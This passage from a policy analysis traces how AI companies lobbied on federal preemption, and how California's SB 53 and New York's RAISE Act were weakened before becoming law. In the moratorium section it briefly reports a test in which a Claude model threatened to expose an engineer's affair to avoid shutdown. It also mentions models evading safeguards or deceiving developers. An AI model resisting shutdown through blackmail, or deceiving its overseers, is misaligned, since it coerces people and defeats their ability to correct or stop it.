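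Meta's silence about extinction in 2025 was not new, because its leaders had hardly warned of catastrophe before. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called fears of extinction "complete B.S." That year Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta focused more on the risks it could already see. But he thought it made sense to worry about biological weapons, and he said he lay awake over an untrustworthy government or company getting very powerful AI first.

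Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, told senators in September 2023 that there was some chance AI "will kill us all". In 2025 he predicted that in the long term AI would be in charge, "not humans". He seems to have meant the prediction more as a forecast than as a plea for action.

In the table below, "none recorded" means that neither the Future of Life Institute nor Pérez-Urbina quotes such a statement from 2025. In the last column, this is weak evidence that no such statement was made, because neither set out to collect remarks about China.

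| Leader | Warned of catastrophe in 2025 | Asked for binding rules | Invoked China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes, on biological threats in July, but only vaguely in May | Opposed prior approval; wanted one light-touch federal framework | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | Yes, through Anthropic's support for SB 53 | Stressed American leadership |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes | None recorded; wanted government institutes to study deception | None recorded |
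| Sundar Pichai, Google | No; said the biggest risk could be missing out | None recorded; wanted policy that does not hold back innovation | None recorded |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft | In passing, on pandemics and weapons | Opposed prior approval; wanted the federal government to lead | Yes |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Predicted that AI would be in charge | None recorded | None recorded |

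### Systematic readings

Selected quotations can support the claim that a chief executive's position has changed or the claim that it hasn't. Three groups of researchers have tried to be more systematic, but none set out to measure exactly what changed in 2025.

An independent panel of eight experts graded eight AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, using 35 indicators and evidence gathered up to 8 November 2025. One indicator covers how openly a company and its leaders discuss extreme risks. The institute concluded that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Z.ai had "spoken more explicitly about existential risks", but that none of the companies had a credible plan for preventing them. In October, Z.ai's chief executive signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be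 done safely. This is some evidence against the idea that American companies must hurry because their Chinese rivals have no such worries.

The institute found OpenAI's leaders more explicit and Altman milder. This is odd, but probably reflects timing, since OpenAI published its recommendations only days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The method has other weaknesses. The experts graded broad areas, such as information sharing, and chose their own weights within each one, so there is no separate score for what leaders said. Some of the listed statements are old, such as Hassabis's comparison of AI with climate change, from October 2023. The institute also campaigns on this issue and organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, although that would more likely lead it to criticise companies for saying too little than to exaggerate how much they said.

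Pérez-Urbina took a longer view and studied what executives and investors had written since 2017. The sample was 14 blog posts, articles and book chapters, two each by seven people, including Altman, Amodei and Pichai. Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences according to whether they expressed or resisted what the study calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to society's problems. Calling AI the engine of all progress counts in favour of the doctrine, for instance, and proposing a law to deal with a risk counts against it. The sentences in favour, weighted for importance and adjusted for the length of the text, give a number P, and those against give a number A. Two scores follow:

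- adherence = P − A
- balance = the smaller of P and A, divided by P + A

A text with P = 10 and A = 5 has an adherence of 5, so it leans towards the doctrine. Its balance is 5/15, or about 0.33, on a scale from 0 (completely one-sided) to 0.5 (even).

Adherence rose over time for five of the seven authors, and four of those five also became less balanced. Pichai went from slightly negative in 2020 to strongly positive in 2025. Altman's two texts are both from 2024. His July newspaper article about whether democracies or authoritarian states would control AI was moderately positive, and his September text was among the most positive in the sample. Amodei's remarks at the 2023 summit in Britain were strongly negative. In his 2024 essay, he was optimistic but paid serious attention to risks.

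These results suggest, but do not prove, that the change in tone began before 2025 and that Altman was already writing about a contest with authoritarian states before Trump won the election. Pérez-Urbina warns that two texts written close together may differ because of their audience and purpose, and only one of the 14, the published text of Pichai's remarks in Paris, comes from 2025. The study included speeches and interviews only if they had appeared as articles or blog posts, and Hassabis and Musk had published nothing that qualified. A text could also show high adherence and still mention danger. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged some risk, then justified it or offered a way to manage it, usually with more technology. If executives normally write this way, counting their warnings is a poor way to judge whether they want regulation.

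De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined what AI companies publish rather than what their leaders say. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "harm", "safety" and "accountability", and had collected 75 documents by July 2025. The companies still described catastrophic dangers, including terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and AI systems deliberately getting around their safeguards. But the companies also wanted to limit what governments did about these dangers. Anthropic wrote that regulation should be "as surgical as possible", and Google recommended caution about changing liability law.

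De and colleagues looked at what was online at one point in time, however, and a company's old pages can stay up for years. In one of the documents, OpenAI calls GPT-4, a 2023 model, "our latest model". The study therefore shows that the companies had left their warnings online, but not that they were still writing new ones. Asking for surgical rules also doesn't necessarily mean opposing rules, since Anthropic asked for them and later supported SB 53.

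### Warnings and requests for rules

On this evidence, company leaders did not stop warning about catastrophic risk. Amodei and Hassabis kept warning much as before. Altman was more reassuring in May and June than he had been in 2023, but by July he was warning about biological threats, and by November OpenAI was discussing whether the field might need to slow down. The first claim in the usual account, that company leaders retreated from their warnings, at best describes Altman for part of the year.

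Company leaders' requests for binding rules did change, but the change was less widespread than critics suggest. Altman dropped his licensing proposal, the most quoted proposal of 2023, and called for a light-touch federal framework that he did not describe. Amodei moved the other way, from Anthropic's lukewarm view of SB 1047 to open support for SB 53. Pichai, Hassabis and Zuckerberg had no proposal as specific as Altman's to withdraw.

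Altman was by far the best known of these people, though, and his change came at an awkward time for the states. He called prior approval disastrous while both legislatures were still considering their bills. OpenAI gave its strongest warning of the year in November, more than a month after Newsom had signed SB 53.

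## What the companies asked Washington for

Two months before Altman told the Senate that prior approval would be disastrous, OpenAI asked the White House to protect it from state AI laws. It did so in response to a public consultation on an AI Action Plan, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy opened in February 2025. Companies, lobby groups and thousands of individuals replied before the 15 March deadline.

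These submissions are better evidence than speeches of what companies wanted from government, because they contain specific requests. They are weaker evidence of what company leaders believed about danger, because the administration had made its wishes clear and companies trying to persuade it had reason to talk about winning rather than extinction. NITRD, the federal research programme that published the replies, describes the plan's purpose as sustaining American dominance and ensuring that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation".

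### OpenAI's offer

Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, submitted the company's 15 pages of proposals on 13 March (Lehane, 2025). He began his case for relief from state law by citing the "781 and counting" AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. He warned that this patchwork risked "bogging down innovation" and undermining American leadership. Most state bills never become law, and the figure covered any subject connected with AI, so a proposal about deepfakes counted as much as the RAISE Act, which Bores had introduced eight days before the submission.

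Lehane then described the Chinese Communist Party as determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He listed four Chinese advantages, including the "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". Regulatory arbitrage here means gaining from rules that bind a competitor but not oneself. He argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is plausible for a company like DeepSeek, which gives its models away online and has few American assets from which a state could collect a fine. But China would gain much only if the rules also slowed American developers down. Lehane wrote that state laws "could impose burdensome compliance requirements" but did not estimate how much they would slow developers down.

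His solution was for the Commerce Department to run a single "front door" through which AI companies dealt with the federal government. Companies that chose to take part would keep officials informed about risks and let them test models. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation and how best*, noted that most of the top developers, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for such testing under President Biden. The government would therefore have been rewarding companies for something they had previously agreed to do without a reward, although Trump had since revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so a new commitment had some value.

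The protection from liability included "preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security", and Lehane gave SB 1047 as his example. Newsom had vetoed that bill, the only state measure Lehane named, almost six months earlier. Lehane's description also fitted SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which he did not mention. He had cited 781 bills of every kind as evidence of a problem, but he singled out for preemption the very few about dangerous frontier models. He conceded in a footnote that preemption would "require an act of Congress", which the White House could not pass itself.

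Lehane wrote that frontier models could worsen the risk of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and he wanted federal officials to coordinate technical standards against these threats. OpenAI could fairly tell critics that Altman had only ever asked for federal rules. But the scheme the company wanted in March 2025 was voluntary, whereas in 2023 Altman had wanted a licence that the government could revoke.

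### What the other developers wanted

Google made a similar request with a different justification in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). It asked the administration to support federal legislation overriding state laws that affect frontier models, arguing that such models are "properly a federal prerogative" and that fragmented rules would slow development. Google did not mention China in this part of its argument, though it wrote elsewhere of a "global AI competition".

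Google also went further than OpenAI in playing down danger, complaining that policymakers had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". It accepted regulation of particular uses of AI, since an autocorrect feature and a system in an emergency room pose different risks, but it did not want developers held responsible for their customers' misuse. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* gave the example of a future version of Gemini helping somebody create a new pathogen. Wiener and Bores had a similar case in mind, and rules written for hospitals or banks would do little about it.

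Meta warned of an "unworkable regulatory environment" and called for federal preemption, according to *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper on the submissions. Most of Meta's filing defended open models, which anyone can download. Meta told the White House that these models were essential to beating China and that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, so the request did not reflect a change in their views.

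Microsoft's position is less clear. When Meyer compared the companies, Microsoft had published only a blog post about chip exports. Carvão and colleagues, who later read its full submission, quote Microsoft on public trust in AI, funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. They do not quote any request for preemption, although Brad Smith told senators in May that he wanted the federal government to lead.

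Anthropic (2025) wrote that if evidence showed critical risks to national security, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems" for those risks. It did not ask for preemption. It reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It also reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about turning biological agents into weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious.

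Anthropic invoked the rivalry with China as freely as OpenAI did. It wanted tighter controls on chip exports, better security against theft at AI laboratories, and more government testing of both American and foreign models. Platformer compared this to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter, because Anthropic had put its safety concerns in the language of national security. The columnist disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, but the company's own text supports the comparison. Companies could therefore cite competition with China to ask for regulation as well as for relief from it. They also disagreed about chip exports. Meyer found that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries to be able to import American chips freely, while Anthropic wanted stricter limits on countries outside the most trusted group.

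Investors were often blunter than the developers. Andreessen Horowitz objected to "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear", and True Ventures warned of a "50-state AI regulatory morass". Trade associations including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable also backed preemption.

### Would state rules help China?

There is a reasonable case for preemption that doesn't involve China. Developers sell the same model in every state, and Andreessen Horowitz argued that a national market, which involves commerce between states, calls for national rules. Small companies can also afford fewer lawyers than Google. But these arguments support having one good federal law, and Congress had not passed any.

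The China argument needs stronger support because it is meant to justify removing state rules even if nothing replaces them. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, identifies and rejects three assumptions behind it: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that regulation substantially slows innovation, and that racing ahead with fewer safeguards makes the country safer overall. He points out that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and warns that the same unregulated models could help terrorists and hostile states.

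The shrinking gap supports arguments on both sides. If America's lead is only a few months, a rule that delays developers by a month matters more than it would if the lead were five years. Abiri's second point is a stronger argument against preempting SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because nobody has shown that publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident would delay a frontier model by even a week.

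### Studies of the 10,068 replies

Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors, six from industry associations, and 14 from other businesses, universities and advocacy groups. They concluded that industry broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation, though companies' priorities differed. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon emphasized speed most, Microsoft and IBM talked more about trust, and Anthropic was a notable exception in pressing for safety. They called federal preemption of state laws "a defining fault line" between industry and civil society groups, which tended to welcome states trying their own rules.

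They also used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort all 10,068 replies by type of author and by "worldview". Each reply could get two worldviews from a list of six, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". The model set aside 485 replies as vague, off-topic or unserious, which left 9,583. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed about 99 percent of the time on the type of author and about 85 percent of the time on worldview. This agreement does not prove the labels are correct, because two models can make the same mistake.

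A bigger problem is that the researchers' instructions to the model listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, and told it to label a reply a "national security hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition. A company that mentioned China was therefore likely to get one of these labels whatever it requested. The labels cannot show whether companies that talked about China were more eager to avoid regulation, because the researchers had partly assumed this in defining them. The close reading of 45 submissions does not have this flaw.

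In *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes a searchable database of the same replies. IFP found that around 93 percent of the replies came from individuals, and that about 95 percent of those concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. The total of 10,068 replies is therefore very weak evidence of public opinion on frontier models. IFP picked out 721 submissions from organisations, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them, and sorted these into 20 topics.

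Of these recommendations, 605 were about gathering evidence of AI's risks, for example through testing or incident reports. IFP found that frontier developers tended to avoid this topic and focus on infrastructure, deregulation and engagement abroad. That description fits Google's submission much better than Anthropic's, which put government testing first among its proposals. Because the country has so few frontier developers, an average for the group can hide the most important disagreement among them.

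In the third analysis, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared 755 submissions from organisations with the plan that the White House published on 23 July. It found that some organisations shared the administration's focus on innovation and others wanted more federal guardrails. Many asked for safeguards on high-risk uses of AI, but the plan contained none. IAPP gives few figures, so its study shows which requests the White House granted more clearly than how many organisations made them.

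None of the three studies includes comparable documents from 2023, so they show where the companies stood in March 2025 but not how far they had moved. Simple word counts are even more likely to mislead. Platformer reported that "safety" appeared just once in the OpenAI and Google submissions. OpenAI's submission contains the word three times, once in the name of the US AI Safety Institute and twice in passages about international standards, but never as a warning. Anthropic used the word mainly in the names of government institutes, yet plainly warned about biological weapons.

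### The moratorium

Lehane had said preemption would need an act of Congress, and in May 2025 House Republicans tried to pass one. On 22 May the House approved a budget bill with a clause barring states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models and systems, with exceptions such as laws that apply to everyone. Abiri records that supporters warned the US could lose the AI race to China without the clause.

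The moratorium was much broader than OpenAI's March proposal. Lehane had offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief, and had singled out laws on frontier model security. The House clause would have given every AI company relief from most AI laws, including rules on biased hiring software, without requiring anything in return. It is therefore hard to treat the clause as OpenAI's request, although Altman had endorsed a single federal approach in May. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to approve the moratorium.

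Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In a New York Times article on 5 June, he called it too blunt for a technology that might change the world within two years. He began with a warning about his own company's product, describing a test in which a Claude model had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. He argued that without a federal plan, the moratorium would stop states from acting and put nothing in place of their laws. He wanted Congress to make frontier developers publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, and accepted that such a standard could then override state laws. He therefore disagreed with the other companies mainly about whether federal rules had to be in place before state laws were blocked.

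Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also objected to the clause in letters to Congress. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain. He then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about children's safety and AI imitations of musicians. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

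The size of the majority is misleading because many of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium still favoured some form of preemption. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the moratorium's supporters knew they had lost, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The vote shows that this version had failed, and perhaps that few senators wanted to defend it in public.

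### From the Action Plan to the executive order

Three weeks later, in the Action Plan, the White House pursued the same idea as far as it could without Congress. It told federal agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit the money if the state's rules might make it less effective. IAPP thought it unclear whether this would affect any existing programme, but saw it as a warning to states. Anthropic welcomed much of the plan and wrote that transparency standards for AI development were still a crucial next step.

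The trade associations kept asking for federal preemption of state AI laws. In October NetChoice (2025), whose members include Google and Meta, told the White House that a "consistent, light-touch national framework" would give companies the certainty to invest, and that going without one would give an advantage to "our global rivals". Republican leaders in Congress then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed again.

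On 11 December Trump signed the executive order on state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the funds that a federal broadband programme did not need for building networks. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. OpenAI had conceded this point in its March footnote.

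The administration made two further attempts to override state AI laws in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

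A state can weaken its AI law without losing in court, as Colorado did. Its 2024 act regulated AI in important decisions such as hiring, and both the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, because Colorado's politicians had been arguing about the act and postponing it since before the executive order.

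The most serious proposal in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years and written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

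Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely largely on transparency and incident reporting, so a bill of this kind matters more for those laws than the Colorado lawsuits do. But on 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one. If Congress gave developers seven days to report a safety incident, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, but the federal deadline would replace California's usual 15-day one.

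By the end of November 2026, twenty months after OpenAI's submission, Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI rules. The companies that wanted preemption had won the president's support but very little change in the law. Democrats were due to take over the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast reported that the leading bill was being rewritten to protect stronger state laws.

### Lobbying and the super PACs

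The companies were also spending more on federal lobbying, and the increase began before 2025. According to lobbying disclosures, OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent roughly $3 million, far below the more than $24 million Meta had spent in 2024. These totals reveal little about what the companies wanted, because the disclosures list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took. Anthropic, for example, fought the moratorium, and its spending grew faster in 2025 than OpenAI's.

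Election spending was much larger and easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants one national AI policy instead of separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, over thirty times OpenAI's federal lobbying budget for the year. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The group's main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave as an individual and OpenAI did not contribute, but voters and legislators were unlikely to ignore his position at the company. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

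The super PAC Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. Its leaders cited the RAISE Act as the reason for opposing him, but its advertisements attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Its funders evidently thought Democratic voters would mind a link to immigration enforcement more than a law regulating AI.

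The campaign showed other state legislators that they could be targeted for sponsoring such a bill. It came too late to influence how Bores and Gounardes first presented theirs. Leading the Future announced its opposition in November 2025, five months after the legislature had passed the RAISE Act and while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign it.

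## How the two bills changed from draft to law

SB 53 started as a small bill, grew in July 2025 and shrank again in September. The RAISE Act was initially much stronger than SB 53, but it lost major provisions in the legislature in June 2025 and more in talks with Governor Hochul that December. By the spring of 2026, the two laws were nearly the same.

### SB 53, from February to September

Wiener began with the least controversial parts of SB 1047. Around the end of February 2025, he published a draft that proposed protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers who could not afford the computing power that companies have. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), a bulletin from a firm that tracks state legislation, noted that he had left out SB 1047's safety reporting requirements. People widely expected him to add some once Newsom's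 Working Group finished its report.

Senator Scott Wiener added publication and reporting duties to his bill on 9 July, about three weeks after the Working Group's report came out. In his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented them as an application of the group's "trust, but verify" approach. The final law keeps these duties in a weaker form.

On 5 September, with the session nearly over, he scaled back the bill. The California State Assembly's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the floor vote, lists 13 changes, nearly all of which reduced developers' obligations or the consequences of not meeting them.

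| Provision | February 2025 draft | Summer text, before 5 September | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, board members and officers | Contractors still included | Employees only, with the widest protection for those who manage safety risks |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety plans and model reports | No | Yes | Yes, with shorter reports and no plan from smaller developers |
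| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Not applicable | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | No | From 2030 | No |
| Assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models | No | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Incident reports | No | Yes, including some incidents without harm | Yes, but mostly only after harm |
| Maximum penalty | Not applicable | $10 million | $1 million |

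The final law narrowed which incidents developers must report. An earlier draft counted the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) as a critical safety incident if it led to a loss of property. Under the final law, theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. Only one of the four kinds of incident that developers must report can occur before any harm: a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception.

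The rule on internal use matters because companies often run their most capable models internally before selling them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that the most serious risks may appear at this stage. Developers must still assess these risks and send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public will not see it.

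### Who wanted SB 53 cut

Committee staff wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It is harder to find out which opponent obtained which change. When San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organisation, asked Wiener soon after the bill passed, he said he could not recall the details. His office would not name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but withheld direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption. A spokesman confirmed that Wiener had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

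The best evidence concerns the whistleblower provisions. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the three groups that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing trade secrets or making unfair accusations. Gandhi thought these concerns deserved some weight, and said that protecting too many people might lead to more abuse of the law.

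The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the September amendments and asked for more. They called a $1 million penalty too high for what might be a "paperwork error", wanted at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and objected to sending the state a summary of internal risks every three months. They also argued that the $500 million revenue threshold would exempt small developers of powerful models, such as DeepSeek. They wrote that the bill failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", which put three of the industry's main lobby groups on record as saying that AI models could cause catastrophic harm. They may have been sincerely worried, or they may have wanted the same rules to apply to their members' competitors.

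OpenAI wanted the opposite for small developers. In an 11 August letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company asked California to exempt startups from rules that larger companies could more easily bear. For large companies, it proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already committed to federal testing, so under this plan it could have complied without doing anything extra for California.

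Lehane repeated his March argument that state laws would burden American companies but not their Chinese rivals, and asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. When OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day, it warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures could slow innovation "without improving safety". SB 53 was the main California bill to which Lehane's proposal would have applied, though he did not name it.

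Lehane got little of what he asked for. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict, which is much narrower than accepting a company's signature on a voluntary code. The September cuts match ordinary business complaints about fines, trade secrets and disclosure more closely than they match anything Lehane wrote about China.

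Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the cuts, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. Anthropic said it would have preferred federal rules but that powerful AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. In its letter to the legislature, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also wrote that the bill would require what Anthropic and other leading developers already did, and that without a law, competition might tempt them to do less.

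Anthropic's endorsement is weak as a statement against interest, because a company gives up little by supporting a duty it already performs and may gain if its competitors have to perform it too. Anthropic endorsed the bill only after Wiener had removed audits and cut the maximum penalty by 90%, so the endorsement does not show whether the company would have backed the summer version.

### How well SB 53 protects whistleblowers

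The whistleblower section has drawn some of the law's strongest criticism. San Francisco Public Press compared it with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways and found it weaker on every measure. Those laws had for years protected people who report dangers that break no law, a protection Wiener had described as "a very bold new step". The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, had both backed early drafts but told the newspaper they were unhappy with the final version.

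The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives a more mixed assessment, explaining that the law grants different rights to two groups of workers.

California's general whistleblower statute already protected any employee who reported a violation of the law to the authorities. But before SB 53, a company that misdescribed its safety testing might not have broken any law. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own published safety plans, report critical incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee in any job who reports a breach of any of these duties is now protected from retaliation.

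Only a "covered employee", whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, can safely report a danger when nobody has broken the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to safety probably qualify, but a court could read the definition of "covered employee" more narrowly.

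The newspaper's harshest claim, that the law protects workers only after harm has occurred, is therefore wrong. It seems to confuse the incidents that companies must report, most of which involve actual harm, with the dangers that employees may report, which need not have caused any. Wiener was right that a worker could come forward before or after the harm. The newspaper's criticism of how much an employee must foresee is stronger. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know that a safety problem would cause enough damage. The employee needs only a reasonable belief, not proof, but even that is hard to form about a new technology when the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

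The institute found several other gaps:

- The law does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.
- A danger that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents may not count, because the definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident.
- A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An engineer who fears that criminals will use a model to attack hospitals under their own direction might have no protection for saying so, unless the developer has also broken a law.
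- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, against up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A worker can also sue for damages, which may be a greater deterrent.

However, the institute credits SB 53 with several practical protections. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report about what they are doing in response, and update their senior leadership each quarter. If a covered employee sues over retaliation, the burden of proof can shift to the company. Restricting some rights to safety staff may also produce better-informed reports, since they know most about the risks.

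California's trade groups had argued that the state did not need special rules for AI because existing law protected whistleblowers. The institute's analysis undermines this argument. California's general statute covers reports of illegal conduct, and much of what could go wrong at an AI company is legal. The case for relying on existing law is considerably stronger in New York.

### The RAISE Act in the legislature

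MultiState reported that Bores's sponsor memo for his March 2025 draft listed four things that AI developers should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) already contained a stronger provision that he left off the list, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

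| Provision | March 2025 draft | June 2025, as passed | Hochul's December proposal | Final law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm addressed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same | SB 53's definition | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Same | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
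| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in more detail than in California |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | No | Not reported | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | Not reported | $1 million and $3 million |

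On 12 May a group of trade associations and think tanks, including the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, sent the legislature's leaders a letter, the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They objected to the annual audits, to fines tied to what a company spent on computing, and to making developers answer for other people's misuse of their models. They also complained that New York was trying to regulate developers anywhere in the country, and warned that the bill might require "affirmative approval" before release. The bill contained no such requirement, though Altman had also objected to prior approval in the US Senate four days earlier.

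The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed in June, at least partly met most of these complaints. Bores and Gounardes removed the audits, replaced the percentage fines with fixed maximums, and limited the act to models developed, deployed or operating in New York. They also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what somebody else did with its model. The March version required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June version required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and that reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced it.

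The close match suggests that the letter, or similar lobbying, had some effect. But the sponsors kept the release ban, probably the provision developers had most reason to dislike.

The June version raised the maximum fines for some developers and lowered them for others, depending on how much they had spent on computing to train their frontier models. It set the maximums at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Those were double what a developer that had spent $100 million faced under the March draft, which were $5 million and $15 million. For a developer that had spent $200 million, the maximums were the same in both versions. One that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million and $150 million under the March draft, so the change was a large cut for the biggest companies.

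### Why the RAISE Act lost its whistleblower section

A section of the March draft, removed entirely by June, protected employees, contractors, unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, and corporate officers. They could report an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm even if the company had obeyed every law, and a company that retaliated could owe each of them up to $10,000.

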